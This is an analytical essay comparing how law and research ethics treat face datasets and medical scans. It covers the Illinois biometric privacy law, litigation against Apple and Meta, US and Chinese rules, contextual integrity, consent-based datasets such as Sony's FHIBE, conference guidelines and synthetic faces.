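Since 2008, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act has barred companies from collecting a scan of someone's face geometry without telling the person and getting written consent. Companies must also publish a schedule for deleting such data. People can sue without waiting for a regulator, and can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

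The law expressly excludes photographs, but courts have let cases go ahead over face geometry that software measured from photographs. As in the GDPR, protection depends on whether the face has been measured. The law makes no exception for pictures that were already public.

A recent ruling on Apple shows how fine the distinction can be. The Photos app on iPhones finds and crops the faces in a user's pictures, then computes an embedding of each face, called a faceprint, to sort the pictures by person. Residents of Illinois sued because Apple had not asked for written consent. On 30 September 2026 a federal judge dismissed the part of the case about cropped faces but let the rest continue (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*). Whether the faceprints are scans of face geometry and whether they can identify anyone remain questions for trial.

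Apple had also argued that it doesn't possess encrypted faceprints because it can't read them. The judge held that Apple controls the data on its servers because it can lock, move or delete that data. Whether Apple also controls the faceprints that stay on people's devices is a question for trial.

The Illinois law treats medical data in the opposite way from research ethics rules. It excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting, as well as X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans and other images used to diagnose or treat illness. A brain scan that software could turn into a recognisable face is therefore outside the law, although HIPAA covers much of the excluded information. Federal judges have even used the exclusion to dismiss suits against websites that let shoppers try on glasses virtually, because glasses are medical devices.

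The law also exempts state and local agencies, and financial institutions covered by a federal banking privacy law. Federal judges in Illinois have accepted that private universities such as Northwestern and DePaul count as financial institutions because they handle student loans. So the law mainly restrains companies, which the Common Rule usually doesn't cover, and may do little to restrain university laboratories that build face datasets.

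Illinois's biometric privacy law also has limited reach outside the state. People pictured in IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset sued Microsoft and Amazon, which had obtained copies. In 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for both companies because what they did with the dataset had not happened mainly in Illinois.

Illinois law has still had more effect on Clearview than European regulators have. In 2022 the company settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed to stop giving most private businesses in the United States access to its database. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a separate settlement that gives the people pictured a collective 23% stake in Clearview, then worth about $52 million. Oddly, this gives them a financial interest in the company that copied their faces.

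### The suit against Meta

In September 2026 two parents, one in Illinois and one in California, and their children sued Meta, accusing it of using Facebook and Instagram photos to develop face recognition for its smart glasses. The families want to represent other users. The case is before a federal court in Illinois and also relies on California law, according to The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026).

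The suit concerns NameTag, an unreleased feature whose code Wired found switched off in Meta's app in June. If Meta turned it on, it would convert faces captured by the glasses into faceprints and compare them with others stored on the wearer's phone. The app had more than 50 million downloads, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. The families also say that Meta trained image generators on users' pictures without proper notice.

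Meta says the suit is "without merit" and misrepresents its work, and that it has been open about how it uses people's information to improve its AI products. According to InternetUA's *Фото мільйонів людей в Instagram могли використати в Meta* (2026), Meta also says it has not released NameTag to consumers or made a final decision on what, if anything, to do with it.

Illinois law restricts collecting face geometry, so Meta could have broken it while developing NameTag, even though the feature is unreleased. But the families have to show that Meta measured faces in users' photographs to develop the feature, and the face-comparison code in an app doesn't reveal which pictures Meta used to train it.

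Meta has used this difficulty in asking an Illinois federal judge to throw out a proposed class action over training AI on users' facial data. It argued that the plaintiffs could not show that their photographs had been used, and that its financial services subsidiary exempts it from the Illinois law, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. The subsidiary argument looks weaker than the universities' version, since a university handles the loans itself. The argument about proof is more serious, because people cannot check whether they are in a private training set, as they could with MS-Celeb-1M because Microsoft had published it.

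Meta has good reason to take such cases seriously. It paid $650 million to settle an earlier Illinois case over face recognition, and in 2024 it agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion. Both sums are far larger than the European fines against Clearview, and Meta has plenty of assets that a court could seize.

### The Justice Department's lower threshold for faces

A US national security rule, 28 CFR part 202, sets a lower threshold for biometric data than for health data. The Justice Department put it into force in April 2025 to keep large amounts of Americans' data away from China, Russia and four other countries. It bans some transactions with those countries, or with people and companies linked to them, and attaches security conditions to others. It applies only above a certain size, which depends on the kind of data:

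| Kind of data | The rule applies to data on more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 people |

Selling 5,000 people's faceprints to a Chinese buyer would put a company over the limit, but selling the same number of people's health records would not. Removing names doesn't change either count. By this measure, the rule reverses the usual order and is stricter about faceprints than health records. A plausible reason is that a foreign government can use faceprints to recognise people, such as intelligence officers, who can't change their faces.

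The reversal is only partial, because the rule uses the narrow definition of biometric identifiers that NIH copied into its draft policy. That definition covers enrolled facial images and the templates that a biometric system makes from them, but not unprocessed portraits, no matter how many people they show. The rule also excludes data that is lawfully available to the public in widely distributed media, including open-access repositories. Most scraped photographs would qualify for that exclusion, so the rule still reflects the old assumption that public data needs no protection. Faceprints computed from those photographs are less clearly excluded, because the developer usually hasn't published them.

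The rule barely addresses research ethics. Whether it applies depends on who receives the data, not on whether the people agreed or how the recipient plans to treat them. It also exempts work done under federal grants, which probably helps explain why NIH drafted its own policy.

### China exempts algorithm training

China's rules on face recognition draw an unusually explicit line between using the software and training it. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security issued the rules in March 2025, and they took effect that June. Organisations that use face recognition generally have to explain why they need it and offer another way to check someone's identity. They need a parent's consent for children under 14, and must register with the authorities once they store the faces of 100,000 people.

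Article 2 says these measures do not apply to anyone who processes faces in China for research and development or algorithm training. A company can therefore train face-recognition software on millions of faces without following the measures, although a shop that uses a face-recognition camera must follow them.

The company still has to obey China's general privacy law. That law allows reasonable use of information that is already public, unless the person refuses, but requires consent if the use would significantly affect the person's rights. It normally requires separate consent for sensitive information, such as biometrics. It is hard to predict how a court would balance these provisions for a scraped training set.

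### One face set and one scan set

The table shows how each law outside research ethics would treat two hypothetical companies if they fell within its territorial scope. The first scrapes photographs of 5,000 people from public websites, sorts them by person and trains a face recogniser. The second gets head CT scans of 5,000 patients from a hospital, without names, and trains software to find tumours. Neither has a government grant.

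| Law | What triggers it | Scraped faces | Hospital scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Identifiability, with stricter rules for some data and purposes | Covered, and probably under the stricter rules once software measures the faces | Covered under the stricter rules, unless the company can't reasonably identify anyone |
| AI Act's scraping ban | Purpose and method of collection | Probably not covered if used only for training | Not covered |
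| European Health Data Space | Health data and its holder | Not covered | Permit system from 2029 |
| Illinois law | Measuring face geometry, by most private companies | Written consent needed | Excluded as medical images |
| 28 CFR part 202 | Recipient, kind of data and number of people | Photographs excluded as public, faceprints less certain | Below the threshold of 10,000 |
| China's 2025 measures | Use of face recognition | Excluded as algorithm training | Not covered |

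Illinois law gives the people in the scraped photographs the strongest protection, because the company would need their written consent and they could sue without a regulator's help. The GDPR covers more people and more kinds of use, but it lets the company assess its own project first. None of the six laws would normally require an ethics board to review the face dataset before training began.

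## Should both kinds of data be reviewed alike?

An independent reviewer should probably assess plans for a face dataset before a team builds it. But the review used for hospital scans would not achieve much, because ethics boards mainly protect the people whose data is collected, and most of the danger from face recognition is to other people.

### Sharing a picture in one setting and not another

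The usual defence of scraping is that the photographs were already public. The best-known reply is the theory of contextual integrity. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argued that people keep a right to privacy even in public, and that information should move in ways that suit the setting it came from. Patients expect a doctor to send test results to a specialist, for example, but not to an employer.

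Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) describes each movement of information by five features: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. Consent is one possible term, and others include confidentiality, sale and legal compulsion. The table applies these features to a child's party photograph and a patient's scan.

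| | Photograph on a family's Flickr page | Same photograph in a training set | Scan during treatment | Same scan in a research dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | A child | The same child | A patient | The same patient |
| Who sends it | A parent | A research team | The radiology department | The hospital |
| Who receives it | Friends and anyone who visits the page | Laboratories, and perhaps companies and police | The patient's doctors | Researchers |
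| Kind of information | A record of a party | An example of one person's face | Evidence about an illness | An example of an illness |
| Terms | The parent chose to post it | Nobody asked the family | Medical confidentiality | Often a waiver or removal of identifiers |

Calling the photograph public describes only who could see it on Flickr and ignores the other changes. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about video cameras. Passers-by can see a person in the street, but that person can usually see them too. A camera removes this reciprocity, as the researchers' long lens did in Colorado.

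The same argument applies to other public data. Danish researchers led by Emil Kirkegaard released details of nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including their usernames, sexual interests and answers to personal questions. Kirkegaard defended the release by saying the data was already public. Zimmer (2018) challenged this defence using contextual integrity, the idea that information should be used according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared, since people had given those answers to find a partner.

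The hospital scan has also gone to new people on new terms, so Nissenbaum's theory gives reason to question the use of both kinds of data. She starts with a presumption in favour of existing expectations but allows some changes, depending on whose interests the new practice serves, how it fits with values such as freedom and fairness, and whether it supports the purposes of the original setting.

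Medical and face images differ in how closely their new uses match the purpose they were made for. Medicine exists partly to find and cure disease, so software that spots tumours serves much the same purpose as the original scan. The main worry about reusing scans is that patients who fear a leak might lie to their doctors or stay away. A face recogniser for police, however, does nothing for a family sharing party pictures. By this reasoning, a scraped face dataset needs a better justification than a set of hospital scans, though its makers often don't have to give one.

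Contextual integrity is less useful for settling disputes. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis predicts that judges who applied the theory would tend to side with companies. People have no settled expectations about a new technology, so someone has to compare it with an older practice, and a company can afford to argue at length for the comparison that suits it. For example, a lawyer could compare a face dataset to a school yearbook or a police line-up, and the choice of comparison would largely decide the case.

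Diamantis writes about courts, but an ethics board could have a similar problem. It normally hears from the researchers who want approval and not from the people in the photographs. An outside member helps only a little.

Nissenbaum has also become more open to adding a sixth feature, how the recipient uses the information. This would help with images, because the same café footage can train software to count customers or to track particular ones.

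### Faces are permanent and easy to capture

People cannot easily replace their faces the way they can change a leaked password. Dulhanty and Wong add that a camera can capture a face from a distance without the person knowing, and that wearing a mask to avoid this draws attention.

People can't replace their faces, which is a good reason to protect face data. But they can't replace their skeletons or cancel a diagnosis either, so permanence doesn't make face data more sensitive than medical data. Faces differ mainly in how often other people can record them, since people show their faces in public but rarely their CT scans.

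The surveillance argument is stronger, and many researchers in the field share the concern. In 2020, *Nature* surveyed 480 people working on face recognition, computer vision and AI. More than half were uncomfortable with private companies or government agencies using face recognition, and more than 40% wanted a ban on using it for real-time mass surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say*. Respondents were fairly comfortable with airport identity checks and phone unlocking.

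The same training set can help build face recognition for phones and for surveillance cameras, so a reviewer can't easily approve one use and refuse the other. Getting consent from the people pictured doesn't solve this problem. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a study whose participants had consented to researchers using their faces. The researchers trained software to distinguish Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces. Critics objected because such software could help the Chinese authorities watch Uyghurs, nearly all of whom had not taken part in the study.

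### What researchers and the public want

In the *Nature* survey, 193 of the 480 researchers (40%) thought face-recognition researchers should get specific informed consent from the people in their images. Others thought following an image's licence terms was enough. Just under half said face-recognition research should need approval from an ethics board, and about a quarter said it depended on the project. Biometric Update reports that far fewer were confident the boards could do the job.

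The field was divided, and even supporters of review had doubts about the reviewers. The survey is six years old, and people with strong views on ethics may have been more likely to answer it.

The US public seems to view face images and medical records similarly, at least in medicine. In *A survey of U.S. public perspectives on facial recognition technology*, Katsanis, Claes and colleagues (2021) asked 2,010 adults to imagine a health study that used their medical records, DNA and facial images. Of these adults, 55.5% were equally worried about the privacy of all three, 20.1% worried most about their medical records, and only 6.6% worried most about their facial images.

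Katsanis and colleagues conclude that facial images don't need more careful handling than medical records or DNA. That supports equal protection, but they asked about a health study that people could choose to join, with names removed, not about strangers copying holiday photographs to train software for the police. People might worry more about the copying, because they trust health researchers more than they would trust an unknown company. In the survey, people who trusted researchers to handle face images responsibly were more comfortable with the study.

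### How much does being in a training set matter?

The direct risk to each person in a face dataset appears to be small. The best evidence is an experiment by Dulhanty and Wong, who tested ArcFace software trained on 5.2 million photographs of 93,431 people from MS-Celeb-1M. They chose 1,000 people in the training set and 1,000 who were not, with 50 photographs of each.

They put one photograph of a person into a gallery with just over a million pictures of other people, and searched the gallery using the person's other 49 photographs. They repeated this until each of the 50 photographs had been the one in the gallery, which made 2.45 million searches for each group.

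| Where the right photograph ranked | People in the training set | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| First | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| In the top 10 | 90.8% | 86.6% |
| In the top 100 | 92.7% | 89.2% |

The face recognition system failed to rank the correct person first about a sixth less often when that person was in the training set. Dulhanty and Wong find this troubling because none of the major open training sets they examined had informed consent.

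The true effect of inclusion could be smaller. The training and test photographs were both taken from pictures of celebrities on the web, so some pictures may have been in both sets. If so, the software would have had a larger advantage with those pictures than with new photographs of the same people. The experiment also tested only one system.

The second column matters more for the argument about review. The software found three-quarters of the people it had never trained on, so refusing to be in a dataset gives a person little protection from being recognised. People in the dataset still have reasons to object, since they may not want to help build the software and a collection that includes their names can leak. But if the harm is being recognised, asking each person for permission does little to prevent it.

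### What about free inquiry, cost and volunteers?

A review requirement for all public data would cover a lot of harmless research. Zimmer (2018) warns against blanket rules for internet research. A ban on quoting tweets, for example, would protect people who never expected an audience, but deny credit to those who wrote carefully for one and might want it. Anil Jain, a prominent biometrics researcher, told *Nature* that bad actions should not "curtail scientific exchange".

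These objections work well against a rule that covers all public information, but are weaker against a narrow one. Regulators could require review when a team sorts faces by person on a large scale, which would exempt a historian with a box of press photographs. Canada's policy already makes a similar distinction by exempting much research on public figures while requiring review of projects that link data from different sources.

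Cost and delay are also concerns, but critics of review sometimes include the cost of obtaining consent in the cost of review. Contacting 2 million people would be extremely expensive, but a board member could read a description of the project at little cost. Boards already have a faster procedure for projects with minimal risk, though even a short delay might be serious for a student with three months to finish a thesis.

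People who agree to take part in research may differ from those who refuse. Katsanis and colleagues found in a survey that only 39.6% of respondents were willing to join a hypothetical health study, while 30.1% were unwilling and the rest were unsure. The researchers warn that studies like this could end up with participants who are unusually relaxed about biometrics. Software trained only on willing people might work less well for everyone else.

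Ethics boards can review a project and waive consent, as they often do for hospital scans, so review doesn't have to limit a dataset to volunteers. Scraped datasets are far from representative themselves. About 48% of the images in COCO, a widely used set of web photographs, come from North America and only 3% from Africa, according to estimates in Xiang, Andrews and colleagues' *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025).

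### Would the same review change anything?

If today's boards had to review face datasets, they would probably approve most of them quickly. They would probably waive consent, as the US health secretary's advisers predicted for AI research, and the rule on long-range effects would keep them from considering most questions about surveillance.

Review would still have some benefit, because a board could ask whether the dataset needs children in it, how long the team will keep the pictures and who will get copies. MegaFace might have been safer if somebody had asked these questions in 2016. But a board's approval would let the team describe the dataset as ethically reviewed even though nobody had considered its most serious risk.

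Changing the rule on long-range effects would fix that, but it would also give review boards much more power over research they dislike. Social scientists would probably resist, as they did in the 1970s. Several other remedies are meant to address part of the problem without changing the federal rules.

### Building a face dataset with consent

The most thorough recent attempt to collect images of people with their consent is Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in 2025 to test whether software works equally well for different people. Xiang and colleagues report that FHIBE contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. All the adults signed consent forms that explained the public release and the use of biometric data.

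Sony funded the project itself, so it probably did not need a board's approval under the Common Rule, but it got approval from a commercial board, WCG Clinical. The project counted as minimal risk, even though it involved publishing people's faces along with their ages and ancestry. A scraped dataset would therefore have a good chance of being classified the same way.

Participants in Sony's dataset had much more control than most patients whose scans are used in research. They received at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to people pictured was 12 times that. They can withdraw at any time and keep the money. Sony also used an image generator to paint over bystanders and details such as number plates, then checked every picture by hand.

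Sony aims to process withdrawals within 30 days, according to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). It uploads a new version of the dataset and emails everyone who downloaded the old one, telling them to delete it. This works only if they comply, and it can't undo research or software people have already produced with the pictures.

FHIBE also shows how difficult it is to obtain valid consent. Sony's suppliers delivered 28,703 photographs, and Sony had to discard 5,855 of them because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because of signs that the people submitting them might not be the people pictured. Some submitters had apparently copied strangers' photographs from the web to earn the fee.

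Xiang and colleagues then checked a random 400 of the remaining participants and found pictures of 14 of them online. If the rate was the same among the rest, roughly 55 more had pictures online. People often post their own photographs, so this doesn't prove fraud, but a few people in the dataset may never have agreed to be there. Fair pay may have made this worse by giving cheats more reason to submit someone else's photographs.

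Sony spent about $308,500 collecting the photographs and another $450,000 on quality checks, legal work and the data platform. That comes to $383 for each person in the final dataset, not counting pay for 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on it at least part-time. Collection alone cost about $30 for each photograph Sony kept. At that rate, the 42 million faces in the cleaned version of WebFace260M would have cost more than $1.2 billion. A project without such detailed labels would cost less, but it would have to cost far less to match the price of a web search.

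The money did buy better information about the people. Participants reported their own age, ancestry and pronouns, which other researchers often guess from a picture. Sony tested three face recognisers and found that all were less accurate for people who use "she". The detailed labels helped trace this to greater variety in their hairstyles. A developer could use this to improve the software without collecting more women's faces.

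FHIBE also differs greatly from web datasets in its geographical mix, with 44.7% of its images from Africa. But it has fewer older people than planned, and its pictures are less varied than web photographs. It scored 70 on one measure of visual variety, compared with 86 to 151 for three web datasets and 29 to 42 for two others made with consent. Many programs performed better on FHIBE than on web photographs, so testing on it may make software look more reliable than it is.

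The dataset also doesn't replace a face-recognition training set, so anyone who wants to train a recogniser still needs millions of faces from elsewhere. Hutiri and Hoag state that users may not train AI with it, except for methods that detect or reduce bias. Users also may not use it to evaluate tools for law enforcement.

Sony excluded residents of Illinois, Texas, California, Washington and mainland China from its project, probably to avoid legal risk. That would be understandable given Illinois's biometric privacy law, but the exclusion meant that some of the people with the strongest legal protection couldn't join a project that tried hard to respect that protection.

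Consent can also go wrong when the people asked are poor. Andrews and colleagues, several of whom worked on FHIBE, mention an attempt to make face data more racially diverse by approaching homeless people of colour. They suggest giving participants continuing control, for example through a trust whose members decide how others may use the dataset. That might work for 2,000 people whom the project can contact, but it's hard to imagine it working for 2 million people who don't know they are in the dataset.

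### Conference rules

Most computer scientists want to publish at conferences, which gives the organisers some power over companies and universities. CVPR, one of the largest computer vision conferences, could reject papers under its 2022 *Ethics Guidelines* if they used human subjects data without appropriate board approval. In 2025, CVPR told authors that new datasets typically need ethics review in most countries, and that the creators were responsible for getting it.

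In its 2026 rules, CVPR asks authors who use personal data to state that a review board approved it. If no board did, they should explain how they got the data and whether the people consented. CVPR encourages authors who use an existing dataset to check both points but doesn't require it. Researchers who train on a dataset someone else scraped can therefore disclose very little about its origins.

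Reviewers can refer a worrying paper to an ethics committee, which advises the organisers. The organisers expect to reject papers on ethical grounds "only in exceptional circumstances". But under the guidelines, authors should not use a withdrawn dataset derived from the Duke footage. This rule is modest but useful, because many papers used that footage after Duke took it down.

ECCV, a large European computer vision conference, has similar guidelines for 2026 and also asks authors how they would remove somebody who wants to leave a dataset. The conference's publisher, Springer Nature, expects papers on human participants and their data to say that an ethics committee approved or exempted the study. Papers that break the publisher's policies could be removed from the proceedings.

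Many of these rules send researchers back to the ethics board. If a university decides that public photographs fall outside the Common Rule, researchers can tell the conference so, and the conference's rules then have the same gap as the federal ones. The code of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, was even narrower when Andrews and colleagues examined it. It required researchers to follow existing procedures for human subjects only if they interacted with people directly, which researchers who scrape photographs from the web don't do.

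FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, recognises part of this problem by warning authors that board approval may not be sufficient. But a conference reviews a paper only after the team has collected the photographs. Rejecting it might discourage future projects, but doesn't help the people already photographed. A company that doesn't want to publish can ignore the conference's rules.

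### Stanford's review of risks to society

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review starts earlier and covers risks that ethics boards leave out. Researchers applying to participating grant programmes describe how their work could harm society or particular groups, and what they will do about it. A panel of academics from different fields discusses this with them and may ask for changes. The researchers can't receive the grant until they finish the process.

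A panel like this could ask a face-recognition team whether police might use its software on protesters, and whether the team should release the trained network. It could also ask a hospital team whether insurers might misuse software that predicts how long patients will live. The review suits both kinds of data because it doesn't depend on whether the pictures were private.

The university tried it for a year with a large AI grant programme. In a small survey, all the researchers who responded were willing to use it again, and 58% thought it had influenced the design of their project. These answers are encouraging, but they don't show that the review prevented any harm. The panel also has to guess about uses that may be years away, and its members' politics could affect their guesses.

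The review takes up academics' time and applies only to projects seeking funding from a participating programme, so it would not have covered Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M. It also does not replace an ethics board, because a team could have a sensible plan for preventing misuse and still treat the people in its photographs badly.

### Controlled access

Another option is to let teams build face datasets but restrict access to them. Many people seem to like this approach for health data. When Katsanis and colleagues described three ways to manage research data, 43.3% preferred access for qualified researchers with health-related questions, and 19.9% preferred making the data as open as possible. Nobody has shown that the same people would accept the use of scraped photographs under those restrictions.

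FHIBE has light access controls. Users create an account and agree to its terms, and Sony records who they are and what they plan to do. This makes withdrawals workable because Sony knows whom to email, but it wouldn't stop a determined user from lying or passing on the files. NIST keeps the photographs itself and runs other people's software on them, which is much safer but requires staff and computers that a small university lab may not have.

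Restricting a dataset to approved researchers can also make it even harder for people to discover that they are in it. People who do not know they are included cannot ask to be removed, which is why Andrews and colleagues call the opt-out from FFHQ, a collection of faces from Flickr, "hollow." IBM's promise to remove photographs had the same weakness. The dataset's owner could let people check whether they are included, but they would probably have to upload a photograph of their face to do so.

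Even with strict limits on copying, a company could follow every condition of access, delete the photographs and still sell anyone the face recognition system it had trained on them.

### Synthetic faces

Synthetic faces could replace all the real ones in a training set. The best synthetic set that Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues tested slightly outperformed a well-known set of real photographs, so accuracy may no longer be a good reason to reject synthetic faces. They are also easy to share, and a developer can create more faces of any age or skin colour without approaching anyone.

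The generators that make synthetic faces have usually been trained on real photographs, often from web collections such as FFHQ. Using synthetic faces may therefore only shift the question of consent to those photographs, which the person training the recogniser has never seen.

A developer could avoid this by training the generator on photographs of people who had agreed. That might require fewer people than training a recogniser directly, although the photographs would still have to be varied enough for the generator to produce convincing new faces. Reviewers should at least ask where the generator's training photographs came from before accepting that a dataset contains no real people.

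Using invented faces would not reduce the surveillance problem, even if everyone whose photos trained the generator had consented. Software trained on these faces can still recognise real people, including those who would have refused to be in the dataset. An ethics board would also be less likely to review such a project, because an invented person isn't a human subject.
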